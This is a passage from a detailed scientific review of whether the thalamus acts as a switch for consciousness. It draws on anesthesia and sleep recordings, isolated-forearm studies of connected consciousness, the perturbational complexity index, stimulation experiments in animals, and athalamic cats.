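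A ten-minute delay is hard to reconcile with these recordings. Verdonck and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from the position and spacing of the electrode contacts in Velly's study, or from the advanced Parkinson's disease of Velly's patients, which alters activity across much of the brain. Verdonck's own patients had long-term pain, which may change how the thalamus responds to propofol.

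The researchers defend their sample of three men by noting that physiologists often rely on two monkeys when they can take many measurements from each. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that the thalamus can change this early, but three men cannot establish the usual order. Each measurement covered at least two seconds, and nobody recorded the exact moment when the men lost consciousness. The men also received the drug so fast that two regions with different sensitivities might have crossed their thresholds at almost the same time. The only man whose cortex clearly changed first was also the only one who had received an opioid before the propofol.

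### The central medial thalamus in rats

Most defenders of a thalamic switch would look for it first outside the sensory thalamus. In *Altered Activity in the Central Medial Thalamus Precedes Changes in the Neocortex*, Baker, Gent and colleagues (2014) placed electrodes in rats' central medial nucleus, which is part of the central thalamus, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, to which it projects. For comparison, they also recorded from the ventrobasal thalamus, a relay nucleus, and from the area of cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers.

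Eleven rats received a steady infusion of propofol while inside a slowly rotating tube. After an average of 48 seconds, they rolled onto their sides and stopped trying to right themselves, which researchers treat as the animal counterpart of losing consciousness. About 30 seconds before this, a brain rhythm of around 40 Hz began to strengthen and slow toward 20 Hz. It appeared at all four recording sites, but its power increased significantly earlier in the central medial nucleus of the thalamus than at the other three.

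The slowing of the rhythm gave a less clear result. Baker and colleagues report that it came significantly earlier in the central medial nucleus than in the ventrobasal thalamus and the whisker cortex, but not significantly earlier than in the cingulate cortex. By this measure, the title's claim that the thalamus changes before the neocortex holds for only one of the two cortical areas, although it holds for both by the other measure. The early change was also confined to the central medial nucleus and did not occur in the ventrobasal thalamus.

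With dexmedetomidine, the thalamus and cortex changed at the same time. Baker and colleagues still consider the central medial nucleus a hub through which sleep and anesthesia begin, partly because the timing of its slow waves relative to those elsewhere shifted suddenly when the rats lost the reflex. That shift suggests the nucleus took part in the transition, but does not show that it started the transition.

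The order of the slow waves cannot settle the question either. In natural sleep, the thalamic waves ran a quarter of a cycle ahead of the cortical waves. But before the analysis, the researchers inverted any thalamic signal that ran a quarter of a cycle behind, to make the rats comparable. Inverting a regular wave turns a lag of that size into a lead, so this step made the thalamus appear to lead.

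### Falling asleep

Baker and colleagues saw a similar early change in nine rats that fell asleep naturally. Just after the rats' muscles relaxed, the fast rhythm changed first in the central medial nucleus, and large slow waves spread across all the recording sites 10 to 20 seconds later.

The delay in humans seems to be much longer. Magnin, Rey and colleagues (2010), in *Thalamic deactivation at sleep onset precedes that of the cerebral cortex*, recorded from electrodes implanted in the thalamus and cortex of patients with epilepsy. As the patients fell asleep, thalamic activity usually declined several minutes before cortical activity. Most physiologists had assumed that both declined at the same time. The delay varied between patients, even for similar areas of cortex, and at any given moment some parts of the cortex were more active than others.

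These recordings support the idea that the thalamus changes first, but they may count against the idea that consciousness depends on it. Magnin and colleagues suggest that the still-active cortex produces hypnagogic hallucinations, the images and voices that some people experience while dozing off, and leads people to overestimate how long they took to fall asleep. If so, people continue to have experiences for minutes after the thalamus has largely shut down. The explanation is speculative, and the thalamus is still partly active during those minutes. But anyone who cites the study as evidence for a thalamic switch has to account for these experiences.

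Once deep sleep is under way, the order can reverse. In *Coordination of cortical and thalamic activity during non-REM sleep in humans*, Mak-McCully, Rolland and colleagues (2017) examined downstates, brief pauses in which most cells stop firing. Where a cortical site and a thalamic site were reliably linked, the cortical downstate came first by an average of about 0.2 seconds. This is probably because the silent cortex stops exciting the thalamus, which then falls silent too. The thalamic downstate controls when the thalamus starts a spindle. The thalamus can therefore change minutes before the cortex as a person falls asleep, even though its later downstates can follow the cortical ones by a fraction of a second.

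### What could reconcile the recordings

| Study | Subjects | Transition | Deep recording site | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velly and colleagues | 25 patients with Parkinson's disease | Propofol or sevoflurane | Subthalamic nucleus and nearby tissue | Cortex first, by minutes |
| Verdonck and colleagues | 3 patients with chronic pain | Propofol | Sensory relay nucleus | Mostly within ten seconds |
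| Baker and colleagues | 11 rats | Propofol | Central medial and ventrobasal nuclei | Central medial nucleus first, by seconds |
| Magnin and colleagues | Patients with epilepsy | Natural sleep | Thalamus | Thalamus usually first, by minutes |

Propofol and sleep both changed the central medial nucleus of the thalamus first in Baker's rats, and propofol changed the thalamus and cortex almost together in two of Verdonck's three patients. These results don't fit the idea that sleep begins in the thalamus and anesthesia in the cortex.

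The choice of nucleus explains more. The ventrobasal thalamus in rats includes the counterpart of the nucleus that Verdonck and colleagues recorded in people. In both species, this relay region changed at roughly the same time as the cortex, so the two propofol studies agree where they overlap. Only Baker and colleagues recorded from the central medial nucleus, and only they found that the thalamus changed early under propofol. We can learn little about either nucleus from Velly's electrode.

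A single drug may even have opposite effects on different thalamic nuclei. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a recent review, describes a computer model of propofol's effect on the alpha rhythm, which runs at about 10 Hz. In waking people, the rhythm is strongest at the back of the head. Under propofol, it fades there and appears at the front. In the model, propofol weakens the h-current in thalamic cells that serve the back of the cortex, and these cells fall silent. Stronger inhibition also makes the circuits between the thalamus and frontal cortex oscillate. If the model is right, the thalamus doesn't change as a unit, so there may be no single time at which it changes.

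There is too little evidence to say more about many nuclei. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a nucleus-by-nucleus systematic review, found only three studies that considered the anteroventral nucleus, and their results conflicted on whether it matters for consciousness.

The order in which the cortex and thalamus changed also differed between propofol and dexmedetomidine in the same laboratory. *Propofol and Sevoflurane Differentially Modulate Cortical Depolarization following Electric Stimulation* (Kratzer, Mattusch and colleagues, 2017) found in experiments on brain tissue that propofol and sevoflurane had different effects on how the cortex responds to stimulation of the thalamus. The choice of drug cannot explain why Velly's results differ from Baker's, since both used propofol. A difference between humans and rats might explain it, but testing this would require recording from the same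 nucleus in both species.

The kind of signal also matters. The earliest sign of propofol in the rats was a stronger rhythm between 20 and 40 Hz, but Velly's frequency measures were designed to detect slowing. Slow waves may be a late sign. In an experiment described in the review of cellular mechanisms, 16 people received increasing doses of propofol, and their slow waves kept growing after they had stopped responding, then reached a plateau while the dose was still rising. A study that relies on slow waves in the thalamus could miss an earlier change in how thalamic cells fire.

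Under propofol, the central medial nucleus most likely changes a few seconds before most of the brain, and relay nuclei change at about the same time as the cortex. For humans, the claim about the central medial nucleus is extrapolated from 11 rats.

### Why going first is not the same as being necessary

The central medial nucleus may change before the cortex because it is more sensitive to propofol. A canary in a coal mine collapses before the miners for the same reason, since it is more sensitive to the gas, but its collapse doesn't cause theirs. The early change in the nucleus would then be a useful warning of what follows without being a cause of it.

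A structure that an anesthetic changes second may still be necessary for consciousness. When someone's heart stops, the cortex fails seconds later for lack of blood, but nobody concludes from this that the cortex is unnecessary. The order also doesn't show which organ's activity constitutes consciousness, since the heart fails first and only enables consciousness by supplying the brain with blood.

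Timing can rule out particular causes. If the central thalamus of a patient under propofol worked normally until after the patient lost consciousness, its suppression could not have caused the loss. Velly and colleagues would have come close to showing this if their electrode had been in the central thalamus. But no order of events can show that the patient would have stayed conscious if propofol had spared the thalamus.

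The order in which an anesthetic affects the cortex and thalamus may not reveal how consciousness returns, since the region affected first need not be the one that has to recover first. *Thalamocortical synchronization during induction and emergence* tracked rhythms shared by the thalamus and the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as propofol took effect and wore off. The rhythms did not disappear in the reverse of the order in which they had appeared. The study suggests that recovery is an active "boot-up" driven by arousal centers lower in the brain.

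To find out whether the early thalamic change matters, researchers have to intervene in it. *Centralising a loss of consciousness to the central medial thalamus* (Rawlings-Mortimer and Dalley, 2024) discusses an experiment that compared GABA receptors in three thalamic nuclei of rats. One type of receptor in the central medial nucleus contributed to the loss of the righting reflex under anesthesia. This is better evidence than any recording that the nucleus helps cause the effects of anesthesia, at least the loss of the reflex. But inhibiting a nucleus can be more disruptive than losing it, as with pentobarbital in the brainstem, so the experiment does not show that a rat needs the nucleus to be conscious.

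## Unresponsive people who are conscious

Most of the experiments on anesthesia measure whether a person or animal responds. When volunteers stop pressing a handle, or rats stop rolling upright, researchers infer that they have lost consciousness. Alkire and colleagues point out that defining unconsciousness this way is as old as anesthesia and can be wrong. *Time rescaling reproduces EEG behavior during transition from propofol anesthesia-induced unconsciousness* counted patients as unconscious whenever they were unresponsive, and calls this approach "pragmatic" but too simple. Propofol might have ended the patients' experience, or only inhibited their frontal lobes and left them unable to act.

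### Three ways to be unresponsive

*Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, a review of research gaps, treats consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness as separate properties. A patient who does not answer her surgeon during an operation may be having no experience at all. She may instead be dreaming of a beach, which researchers call disconnected consciousness because the experience has nothing to do with her surroundings. Or she may be conscious and connected, hearing every word but unable to reply.

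A patient who is aware of her surroundings can fail to respond for several reasons. A muscle relaxant may have paralyzed her. Low doses of ketamine can take away the motivation to follow commands, and some other anesthetics block working memory, so a patient may forget the request before acting on it.

Asking her afterward doesn't solve the problem, because anesthetics cause amnesia at doses well below those that stop people responding. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* that neither behavior nor later reports reliably show that someone was unconscious.

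### The isolated forearm technique

Anesthesiologists can detect some connected patients by keeping one hand free of the muscle relaxant. They inflate a cuff around the patient's arm to stop blood from reaching the hand, then inject the relaxant into the bloodstream, which paralyzes the rest of the body. Someone then asks the patient to move the free hand, and a patient who does so can answer further questions with hand signals.

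In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues used the technique in routine surgery at six hospitals, Medical Xpress (2016) reported. They tested patients just after intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube into the windpipe. About 12 of the 260 patients (4.6 percent) responded, and almost half of those indicated that they were in pain, according to the trade publication Becker's ASC. Sanders and colleagues consider their figure a conservative estimate. Earlier data had suggested a rate of up to 37 percent after a painful stimulus.

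A later international study tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40. About one in ten responded to commands, and none of them remembered the commands after surgery, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). PAINWeek reported that women were more likely to respond than men.

The highest rate comes from a meta-analysis by Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018). *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a recent review, reports that 393 of the 1,131 patients in the meta-analysis's 22 studies (34.8 percent) responded at some point while anesthesia was beginning or under way. The other two rates counted only responses just after intubation, so they measure something different. The pooled studies also used various anesthetic regimens, some of which may have been lighter than patients now routinely receive.

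Even the lowest of these rates is far higher than the rate at which patients remember being awake, usually estimated at about one in every 1,000 or 2,000 operations. Alkire and colleagues describe patients who carried on a conversation by hand signals and later denied ever having been awake. Such a conversation is hard to explain as a reflex, even if simply moving a hand on command might be automatic, like pulling away from a flame.

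EEG does not reliably reveal connected consciousness either. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, found that patients could respond even when their frontal EEG showed the combination of alpha rhythm and slow waves typical of anesthesia.

The volunteers in the brain-scan studies had not received muscle relaxants, so paralysis cannot explain why they stopped pressing handles. A likelier complication is that they were dreaming.

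### What people report after waking

Dream reports in the experiment by Kantonen and colleagues varied by drug. Among the unresponsive men the team could interview, 15 of 18 reported experiences after dexmedetomidine, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 4 of 11 after propofol. None of the unresponsive men on S-ketamine was fit to be interviewed right after the infusion, so the evidence that ketamine causes vivid dreams comes from delayed reports in other studies.

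None of these unresponsive men reported being aware of his surroundings, but this is weak evidence that they were disconnected. Only one of the responsive men reported such awareness, though they were plainly connected, since they had been pressing handles when a voice asked them to. If the responsive men forgot being aware of their surroundings, the unresponsive men could have forgotten it too.

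Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, reduced this problem by waking people during the infusion and questioning them at once. Their experiment was the earlier radioactive-water study by the same group in Turku, Finland. Eighty percent of interviews yielded some report of experience, both after propofol and after dexmedetomidine. The figure includes "white reports", in which a man was sure he had experienced something but could not say what. Only two men, one on each drug, reported anything that showed they had been aware of the room while unresponsive.

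The rise from 36 to 80 percent with propofol between the two experiments suggests that men interviewed later had forgotten their dreams, although the white reports may account for part of the rise. The 80 percent may also be too high for unresponsive people in general. Six of the 19 men on propofol and four of the 20 on dexmedetomidine could not be woken while the dose was held constant. These men had more of the drug in their blood than the others, and nobody could ask them what they had experienced.

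Ordinary sleep gave similar results. Thirty-seven of the same men returned, stayed awake overnight, and then napped in the scanner. They reported experiences in 71 percent of interviews. The group's later paper, *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, cautions that the drug doses produced a state closer to moderate sedation than to surgical anesthesia. Patients under deeper anesthesia may dream much less often.

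### What the thalamus did in the Turku scans

Scheinin and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of losing touch with the world from the drugs' other effects. They raised each man's dose in steps and played him ten recorded sentences at each step. He had to press one handle if the last word made sense and the other if it didn't. Once he stopped pressing either handle, the researchers held the dose steady, scanned him, and then tried to wake him by saying his name and, if necessary, shaking his shoulder. If he woke, they scanned him again. Each scan covered about 90 seconds.

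Both drugs reduced relative blood flow in the thalamus and much of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex, compared with drug-free waking. These reductions had already begun in men who were sedated but still responding, so they could not by themselves explain the loss of response. The changes were much more localized when the dose was held constant. When men woke, relative blood flow rose in the thalamus, cingulate cortex and angular gyri, with little consistent change on the outer surface of the cortex. It fell in the same regions when men became unresponsive, and when sleep-deprived men fell into light sleep.

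The scans of men waking up are the strongest part of this evidence because the drug concentration hardly changed. For propofol, the scans of men losing responsiveness are weaker evidence. Only two men became unresponsive again at a constant dose, so the researchers had to compare unresponsive men with the same men at a lower dose.

Shaking a person awake increases arousal as well as connectedness, and the thalamus might respond to the arousal or to the shaking itself. The experiment separates connectedness from the drug's general effects, but not from arousal.

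The interviews by Scheinin and colleagues support a narrower claim than their description of the network as "critical for human consciousness". Most of the men they could interview had been conscious while their thalamic blood flow was low, so waking restored their contact with the world but usually not experience itself. The thalamus was still active in these men, however, so their dreams don't show that a person can have experiences without one.

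### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, ten volunteers receive an anesthetic until they all stop responding. Their thalamic activity falls by an average of 15 percent. When researchers wake them, eight describe dreams and two remember nothing. For simplicity, we assume that all ten reports are accurate.

If thalamic activity tracks experience, it should have fallen only in the two volunteers who had no experiences and stayed the same in the eight who dreamed. For the average fall across all ten to be 15 percent, activity in those two would have had to fall by 75 percent. If thalamic activity tracks connection to the world, it should have fallen by about 15 percent in all ten, because all ten had lost that connection.

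Researchers who compare only responsive with unresponsive states would find a 15 percent fall in either case. They might then report that the thalamus shuts down when people lose consciousness, although eight of the ten never lost it. To distinguish the two explanations, they would have to compare the dreamers with the two people who had no experience.

The dexmedetomidine group in Kantonen's experiment resembles this example. Of the 18 men interviewed, 15 reported experiences. If thalamic metabolism tracked experience, the other three would have had to account for nearly all of the difference in metabolism. Disconnection is a more plausible explanation. The propofol results are less clear because seven of the 11 men reported nothing, though some of them may have forgotten their dreams.

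### A measure that does without behavior

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is meant to detect consciousness without asking the person to move or remember anything. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and an EEG records the response. A computer averages the responses to many pulses and scores how complex the pattern is across the cortex and over time. The score is high if many areas respond, each with its own timing, for a relatively long time. It is low if the response stays local and dies out quickly, or if it spreads everywhere in the same form.

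The method comes from integrated information theory, which holds that a conscious system must be both unified and able to enter many different states. But one can use the score without accepting the theory. Mao (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Cerebral Cortex in Consciousness*, describes a benchmark study of 150 people in which a single cutoff separated all conscious conditions from all unconscious ones. The score is high in waking, in REM sleep and under ketamine, and low under propofol, xenon and midazolam. People in REM sleep and under ketamine are often dreaming, so the score seems to track experience rather than connection to the environment.

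PCI still depends indirectly on memory, because researchers tested it against people's reports of whether they had been conscious. People in the low-scoring states reported no experiences on waking. If some of them had dreamed and forgotten, the cutoff may be too high.

### The thalamus's part in the score

Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, found evidence that the PCI score does not depend only on the cortex, which would make it less useful for settling disputes about the thalamus. They sent small electrical pulses directly into the cortex of mice and recorded from 30 electrodes on the skull, while thin probes recorded the firing of hundreds of cells in the cortex and thalamus.

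When a pulse reached the deep layers of the cortex in a resting, awake mouse, cortical cells fired within a few milliseconds and thalamic cells about seven milliseconds later. Both regions went quiet before the thalamic cells fired again, many of them in bursts. The cortical cells followed about 36 milliseconds later. This second round of cortical firing coincided with a late wave in the EEG, roughly 180 milliseconds after the pulse. In all 13 mice analyzed, the late wave was larger on trials in which more thalamic cells burst.

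The researchers scored the responses with PCIst, a variant of PCI that counts transitions between states in the EEG response. The average across eight mice was 55 at rest, 40 while running and 14 under isoflurane. Thalamic bursts were most common at rest, rarer during running and almost absent under isoflurane. In the awake mice, the bursts helped to prolong the cortex's response. These results fit poorly with the original thalamic switch hypothesis, in which bursting cuts the cortex off.

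Running mice are presumably no less conscious than resting ones, yet their PCI scores were more than a quarter lower. Claar and colleagues suggest that this may be because thalamic bursts were rarer during running. If so, a change in the thalamus can lower PCI without any loss of consciousness.

But the thalamus does not account for the whole score. Pulses to the upper layers of the cortex affected only about 5 percent of the recorded thalamic cells, compared with 38 percent for deep pulses. Awake mice still scored 36 on average with the shallow pulses, about twice the average under anesthesia.

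Claar and colleagues inferred the thalamus's role from timing and correlation, and did not silence it to see whether the late wave disappeared. The result may also not fully apply to people. Human responses to magnetic pulses lack the two distinct waves seen in mice, and mice have proportionally more of the deep cortical cells that project to the thalamus.

If the human score depends partly on the thalamus, PCI could miss consciousness in a patient with no working thalamus. A low score might mean that the patient is unconscious, or that the cortex still supports experience but lacks the returning thalamic signals that normally make its response complex. A high score would be much more informative, because it would show that the cortex could produce a complex response without the thalamus.

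## Waking animals by stimulating the thalamus or the cortex

If an anesthetic makes an animal unconscious by suppressing its thalamus, then exciting the thalamus should wake the animal while the drug is still in its blood. Several laboratories have tried this in rats, mice and monkeys, and it often works. But researchers have also roused animals by exciting the cortex, the midbrain or even the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, so it is unclear how much success with the thalamus proves.

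### Nicotine in the central thalamus

The thalamus contains many nicotinic receptors, which respond to acetylcholine and nicotine, and anesthetics strongly inhibit them. *Thalamic Microinjection of Nicotine Reverses Sevoflurane-induced Loss of Righting Reflex* (2007), from Alkire's group, tested whether this inhibition helps cause unconsciousness. The researchers implanted thin tubes in rats, aimed at either the thalamus or control sites. A week later, they gave the rats enough sevoflurane to abolish the righting reflex, about 1.4 percent of the inhaled gas. They then injected nicotine without turning off the sevoflurane, and some rats righted themselves.

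*Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* (Honjoh, Sasai and colleagues, 2018) discusses this experiment together with a similar one that used an antibody against a potassium channel. Infusions centered on the central medial nucleus roused rats in 75 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for infusions above or below it, so the location seems to matter. But the awakenings were slow to start and brief. Nicotine took about five minutes to work, and its effect lasted about one minute. The antibody took three minutes, and its effect lasted six or seven. The infusions often caused seizures and were large enough that the drug may have acted mainly outside the nucleus.

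The experiment also does not show that sevoflurane works by blocking nicotinic receptors, or that it works through the thalamus, because a treatment can reverse a condition without acting on its cause.

### Electrical stimulation in monkeys

Bastos and colleagues gave two monkeys a continuous infusion of propofol, at full speed for 20 minutes and then at half speed. During the slower infusion, they passed current through electrodes in the central thalamus for 28.5 seconds at a time, over 22 sessions. They scored three signs of waking on a scale from 0 to 2: how far the eyes opened, whether the monkey blinked at puffs of air, and whether it moved its mouth, arms or body. In the best trials, the monkeys showed all three signs with the propofol still running.

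The average trial was less impressive. The researchers set each monkey's "high" current at a level that produced an average score above 2, and a monkey could score 2 just by opening its eyes fully.

Recovery in the cortex was partial too. During stimulation, slow-wave power in four cortical areas moved 44 to 89 percent of the way from its anesthetized level to its drug-free waking level, while firing rates moved only 6 to 33 percent of the way. Judging the cortex by slow waves alone would therefore overestimate how far its cells had recovered. Heart rate overshot its waking level, and prefrontal power between 8 and 25 Hz moved further away from its waking level. In the first 30 seconds after the current stopped, the recovery in slow waves fell to between 7 and 31 percent.

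Bastos and colleagues compared high and low current at the same site, so their experiment could not show whether the site mattered. In a 2020 study, Redinbaugh and colleagues compared sites in anesthetized monkeys. According to Mao, stimulating the central lateral nucleus roused the monkeys, but stimulating the mediodorsal nucleus did not. The central lateral nucleus projects to both frontal and parietal cortex, while the mediodorsal nucleus connects mainly with prefrontal cortex. The site therefore matters, and a nucleus may have to project to a large area of cortex for its stimulation to wake an animal.

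### Matrix cells in mice

An electric current excites whatever lies near the electrode, including nerve fibers that are only passing through. Optogenetics avoids this problem. Researchers make chosen cells produce a light-sensitive channel, often by injecting a virus, and then excite those cells with light from an implanted optical fiber.

Honjoh and colleagues used this method on the matrix cells of the ventromedial nucleus in mice. The nucleus lies outside the central thalamus, but its matrix cells send fibers to the surface layer of almost the entire cortex. On average, these cells began firing faster about 16 seconds before a mouse woke from non-REM sleep, roughly nine seconds earlier than cells in the motor cortex did.

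Light woke the mice from non-REM sleep within ten seconds in more than 80 percent of trials. With a channel that stays open longer, five seconds of light kept them awake for minutes. Exciting a relay nucleus for the whiskers in four other mice neither woke them sooner nor kept them awake longer.

The researchers also tested six mice under both sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine. Light in the ventromedial nucleus replaced the slow waves with faster activity in all six. Five moved their limbs, and four righted themselves, taking from 54 seconds to more than four and a half minutes.

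The same stimulation did not wake mice from REM sleep. The ventromedial cells already fire at about 75 percent of their waking rate in REM sleep, and Honjoh and colleagues suggest that they may help to sustain it. If mice dream during REM sleep, these cells are active whenever mice are having vivid experiences, whether awake or asleep. That is what we would expect if the cells contribute to experience, although they could also be active simply because the cortex is. (The sleep-like thalamic recordings from epilepsy patients in REM sleep may have come from other nuclei.)

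Stimulating the central thalamus does not always prolong waking. Honjoh and colleagues cite a study that used a drug to activate cells across several midline and intralaminar nuclei, including the central medial nucleus. Fast activity in the cortex increased, but the animals spent no more time awake.

### Silencing the same nucleus

Honjoh and colleagues also inhibited ventromedial cells, which bears more directly on necessity. They gave five mice an artificial receptor that inhibits these cells when a particular drug binds to it, and compared them with four mice that lacked the receptor. They injected the drug just before dark, when mice become active. Over the next six hours, the mice with the receptor were awake 53.5 percent of the time and the control mice 70.9 percent.

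Inhibiting the nucleus may not account for all of that difference. After an injection without the drug, the mice with the receptor were awake 59.9 percent of the time and the controls 68.1 percent. That gap was not statistically significant, but with so few mice, the two groups may have differed from the start. Even with the nucleus inhibited, the mice were awake for more than half of the six hours.

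This kind of inhibition may leave some cells firing, and that activity could have kept the mice awake, but older experiments make this explanation less likely. Researchers injected muscimol, a drug that activates GABA receptors, into the ventromedial nucleus on both sides of the brain. The animals froze in place but kept their righting reflex. Exciting the nucleus can therefore restore a reflex that animals keep when it is inhibited. Muscimol can spread to neighboring tissue, but that would only have inhibited more of the brain.

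None of this tests the whole thalamus, because other nuclei also contain matrix cells.

### Waking animals through the cortex

Many researchers believe that the cortex is part of what makes up consciousness and that the brainstem only supports it. If they are right, exciting the cortex directly might wake an animal whose arousal system is disabled. *Behavioral and cortical arousal from sleep, muscimol-induced coma, and anesthesia* (Mao, Cavelli and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mice whose excitatory cortical cells responded to light. Light on either the parietal or the medial prefrontal cortex always woke the mice from both non-REM and REM sleep, although REM sleep required stronger or longer pulses. Stimulating the ventromedial nucleus, by contrast, had not worked in REM sleep.

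The researchers then put mice into a coma-like state by injecting muscimol into the midbrain reticular formation. After about 40 minutes, the mice lost their righting reflex and large slow waves dominated their EEG. Five mice that the researchers left alone stayed in this state for an average of just over two hours.

Mao's thesis includes a version of the paper that reports how often stimulation reversed the coma. Four or five pulses of light a second to the parietal cortex made mice right themselves, or at least try to, in every experiment. Five pulses a second to the prefrontal cortex did so in four of five experiments. With one pulse every two seconds, parietal stimulation worked in 60 percent of cases and prefrontal stimulation never did. These figures overstate the recovery somewhat, because they count attempts as successes. The mice were also partly responsive before the light came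 on, averaging 3.8 out of 12 on a test of their reactions to six stimuli.

Stimulation did less under deep anesthesia. Nine mice received sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine at doses that reduced their score on the same test to zero. Strong light over the parietal cortex reduced their slow waves, while light in the prefrontal cortex had little or no lasting effect on the waves. None of the mice righted itself or tried to, even when the light was stronger than in the coma experiments. An active cortex in a motionless animal is also typical of REM sleep, so the mice given parietal stimulation may have been conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. Alternatively, the light may have changed their brain waves without restoring any experience, and slow waves alone are not enough to tell which happened.

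Four of Honjoh's six mice, given the same two drugs, had righted themselves when light excited the ventromedial nucleus. Mao and colleagues suggest that the thalamus was a better target because ventromedial cells reach most of the cortex, the basal ganglia and the midbrain, while the light in their own experiment excited only one area of cortex. Honjoh's doses were lower, but Mao and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because both experiments used the minimum needed for stable anesthesia. It's hard to be confident without a comparison at the same dose in the same strain of mice.

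### Other sites that can rouse an animal

Gao, Proekt and colleagues (2019), in *Activating an anterior nucleus gigantocellularis subpopulation triggers emergence from pharmacologically-induced coma*, roused rodents by activating cells in the medulla. They used isoflurane to suppress the cortex until it was silent except for occasional bursts of activity. They then injected drugs that block GABA receptors, which released a group of medullary cells from inhibition. The injections roused 33 mice and five rats. Animals righted themselves, scratched and washed their faces while still breathing the anesthetic. The same treatment also worked in mice in a coma caused by an insulin overdose.

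*Activation of Glutamatergic Neurons in the Supramammillary Nucleus* reports that exciting this part of the hypothalamus also roused mice from sevoflurane anesthesia. *Anesthetic State-Dependent Bidirectional Control of States of Consciousness* reports the same result for the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. Mao also describes a 2018 experiment in which Pal and colleagues infused stimulating drugs into the prefrontal cortex of rats. Some of the rats righted themselves, but the infusion lasted more than 12 minutes, so the drugs could have spread below the cortex.

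| Site | Method | Anesthetic | Animals that righted themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial thalamus | Light | Sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine | 4 of 6 mice |
| Ventral tegmental area | Light | Sevoflurane | 4 of 7 mice |
| Prefrontal cortex | Drugs | Sevoflurane | 4 of 11 rats |
| Parietal or prefrontal cortex | Light | Sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine, higher doses | 0 of 9 mice |

Researchers can also rouse animals by stimulating sites outside the thalamus, but the samples are too small and the methods too different to rank the sites. Gao and colleagues also point out that selective damage to parts of the reticular activating system rarely causes permanent unconsciousness, even when it affects both sides, so stimulating a site can rouse an animal even if the site isn't necessary for consciousness.

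Moruzzi and Magoun had already found something similar for the thalamus in 1949. According to Mao, they could activate the EEG of anesthetized cats by stimulating the intralaminar thalamus, but could also activate it after destroying that area. The result concerns brain waves, not behavior, and much of the thalamus was still intact.

A defender of the thalamus can reply that stimulating the other sites always works by exciting the thalamus. Gao's injections into the medulla changed a marker of cell activity in 56 brain areas, including several brainstem arousal centers, so stimulation at one site clearly can work through others. The thalamus may be a common route for all of them, and so could be necessary even though animals can be roused from many places.

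### Whether cortical stimulation works through the thalamus

Mao's experiment does not rule out this reply, even though the light excited the cortex directly, because the mice still had a thalamus. Muscimol in the midbrain deprived the thalamus of excitation from the brainstem but did not inhibit it directly, so signals from the cortex could still have excited it. The light-sensitive cells were spread across the cortical layers, including the deep layers that project to the thalamus. Claar and colleagues found that exciting those layers recruits the thalamus in awake mice. Mao and colleagues recorded only from the cortex, and they acknowledge that the mice may have woken through connections within the cortex, through loops between cortex and thalamus, or with help from the brainstem.

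Cortical stimulation activated the cortex of mice under deep sevoflurane or dexmedetomidine anesthesia without waking them. This is consistent with a role for the thalamus, because both drugs suppress the thalamus as well as the cortex. But they also suppress the brainstem and the basal ganglia, and suppressing either might be enough to stop a mouse from standing up.

To find out, researchers could repeat the coma experiment while silencing the entire thalamus. If stimulating the cortex with light still made the mice right themselves, the thalamus would not be necessary for waking them in this way. If the mice stayed down, the result would be ambiguous, because they might need the thalamus to be conscious or only to turn the cortex's activity into movement.

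## Animals without a thalamus and the pathways that keep them awake

Removing the thalamus is the most direct way to test whether an animal needs it to be awake. In the early 1970s, Jaime Villablanca and a colleague removed it from cats by suction. Grady and colleagues report that these "athalamic" cats lost the entire thalamus except for the lateral geniculate bodies, which relay signals from the eyes. The cats were awake and moving after one to three days, but a normal waking EEG did not return for ten days.

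### What the athalamic cats could do

Divac (1980), in *Functions of the Neostriatum*, reports that the athalamic cats showed "obstinate progression", walking forward until they met an obstacle and then continuing to push as if to get through it. Cats that have lost most of their cortex do the same. The athalamic cats had also lost the usual routes by which sounds and touches reach the cortex, though signals from the eyes could still get there.

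Walking is weak evidence that a cat's forebrain, the part of the brain above the brainstem, is awake, because cats can walk with no cortex and almost no thalamus. In *EEG and behavioral studies of chronic cats without neocortex and striatum*, Villablanca and Marcus describe cats that walked on the second day after losing their cortex and the striatum, a large part of the basal ganglia. According to Divac, the thalamus degenerates almost completely after this operation, leaving the hypothalamus as the highest part of the brain still largely intact. These cats don't eat on their own, clean themselves or mate, but they can walk and escape punishment, which they may have learned to do.

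The brainstem can even wake and sleep on its own schedule. In *Sleep-waking states develop independently in the isolated forebrain and brain stem*, Villablanca (2001) describes cutting through the midbrains of kittens and keeping them alive for up to 135 days. The forebrain and brainstem developed their sleeping and waking states separately. So when an athalamic cat got up on the second day, perhaps only its brainstem was awake.

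The EEG is a better guide to the forebrain, but an abnormal EEG doesn't prove that an animal is unconscious. Grady and colleagues describe people who took atropine, a drug that blocks some of the receptors for acetylcholine. At low doses their EEG slowed, their mood fell and they struggled with complex mental tasks, yet they stayed awake and could hold a conversation. The athalamic cats might also have been conscious during the ten days when their EEG was abnormal.

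After those ten days the cats had both waking behavior and waking rhythms, with hardly any thalamus. The delay may mean that the cortex normally relies on the thalamus and needed time to adjust to its loss. But the surgery itself could also explain it, because suction tears out passing fibers too and major brain surgery can disturb the EEG.

### Killing the cells and sparing the fibers

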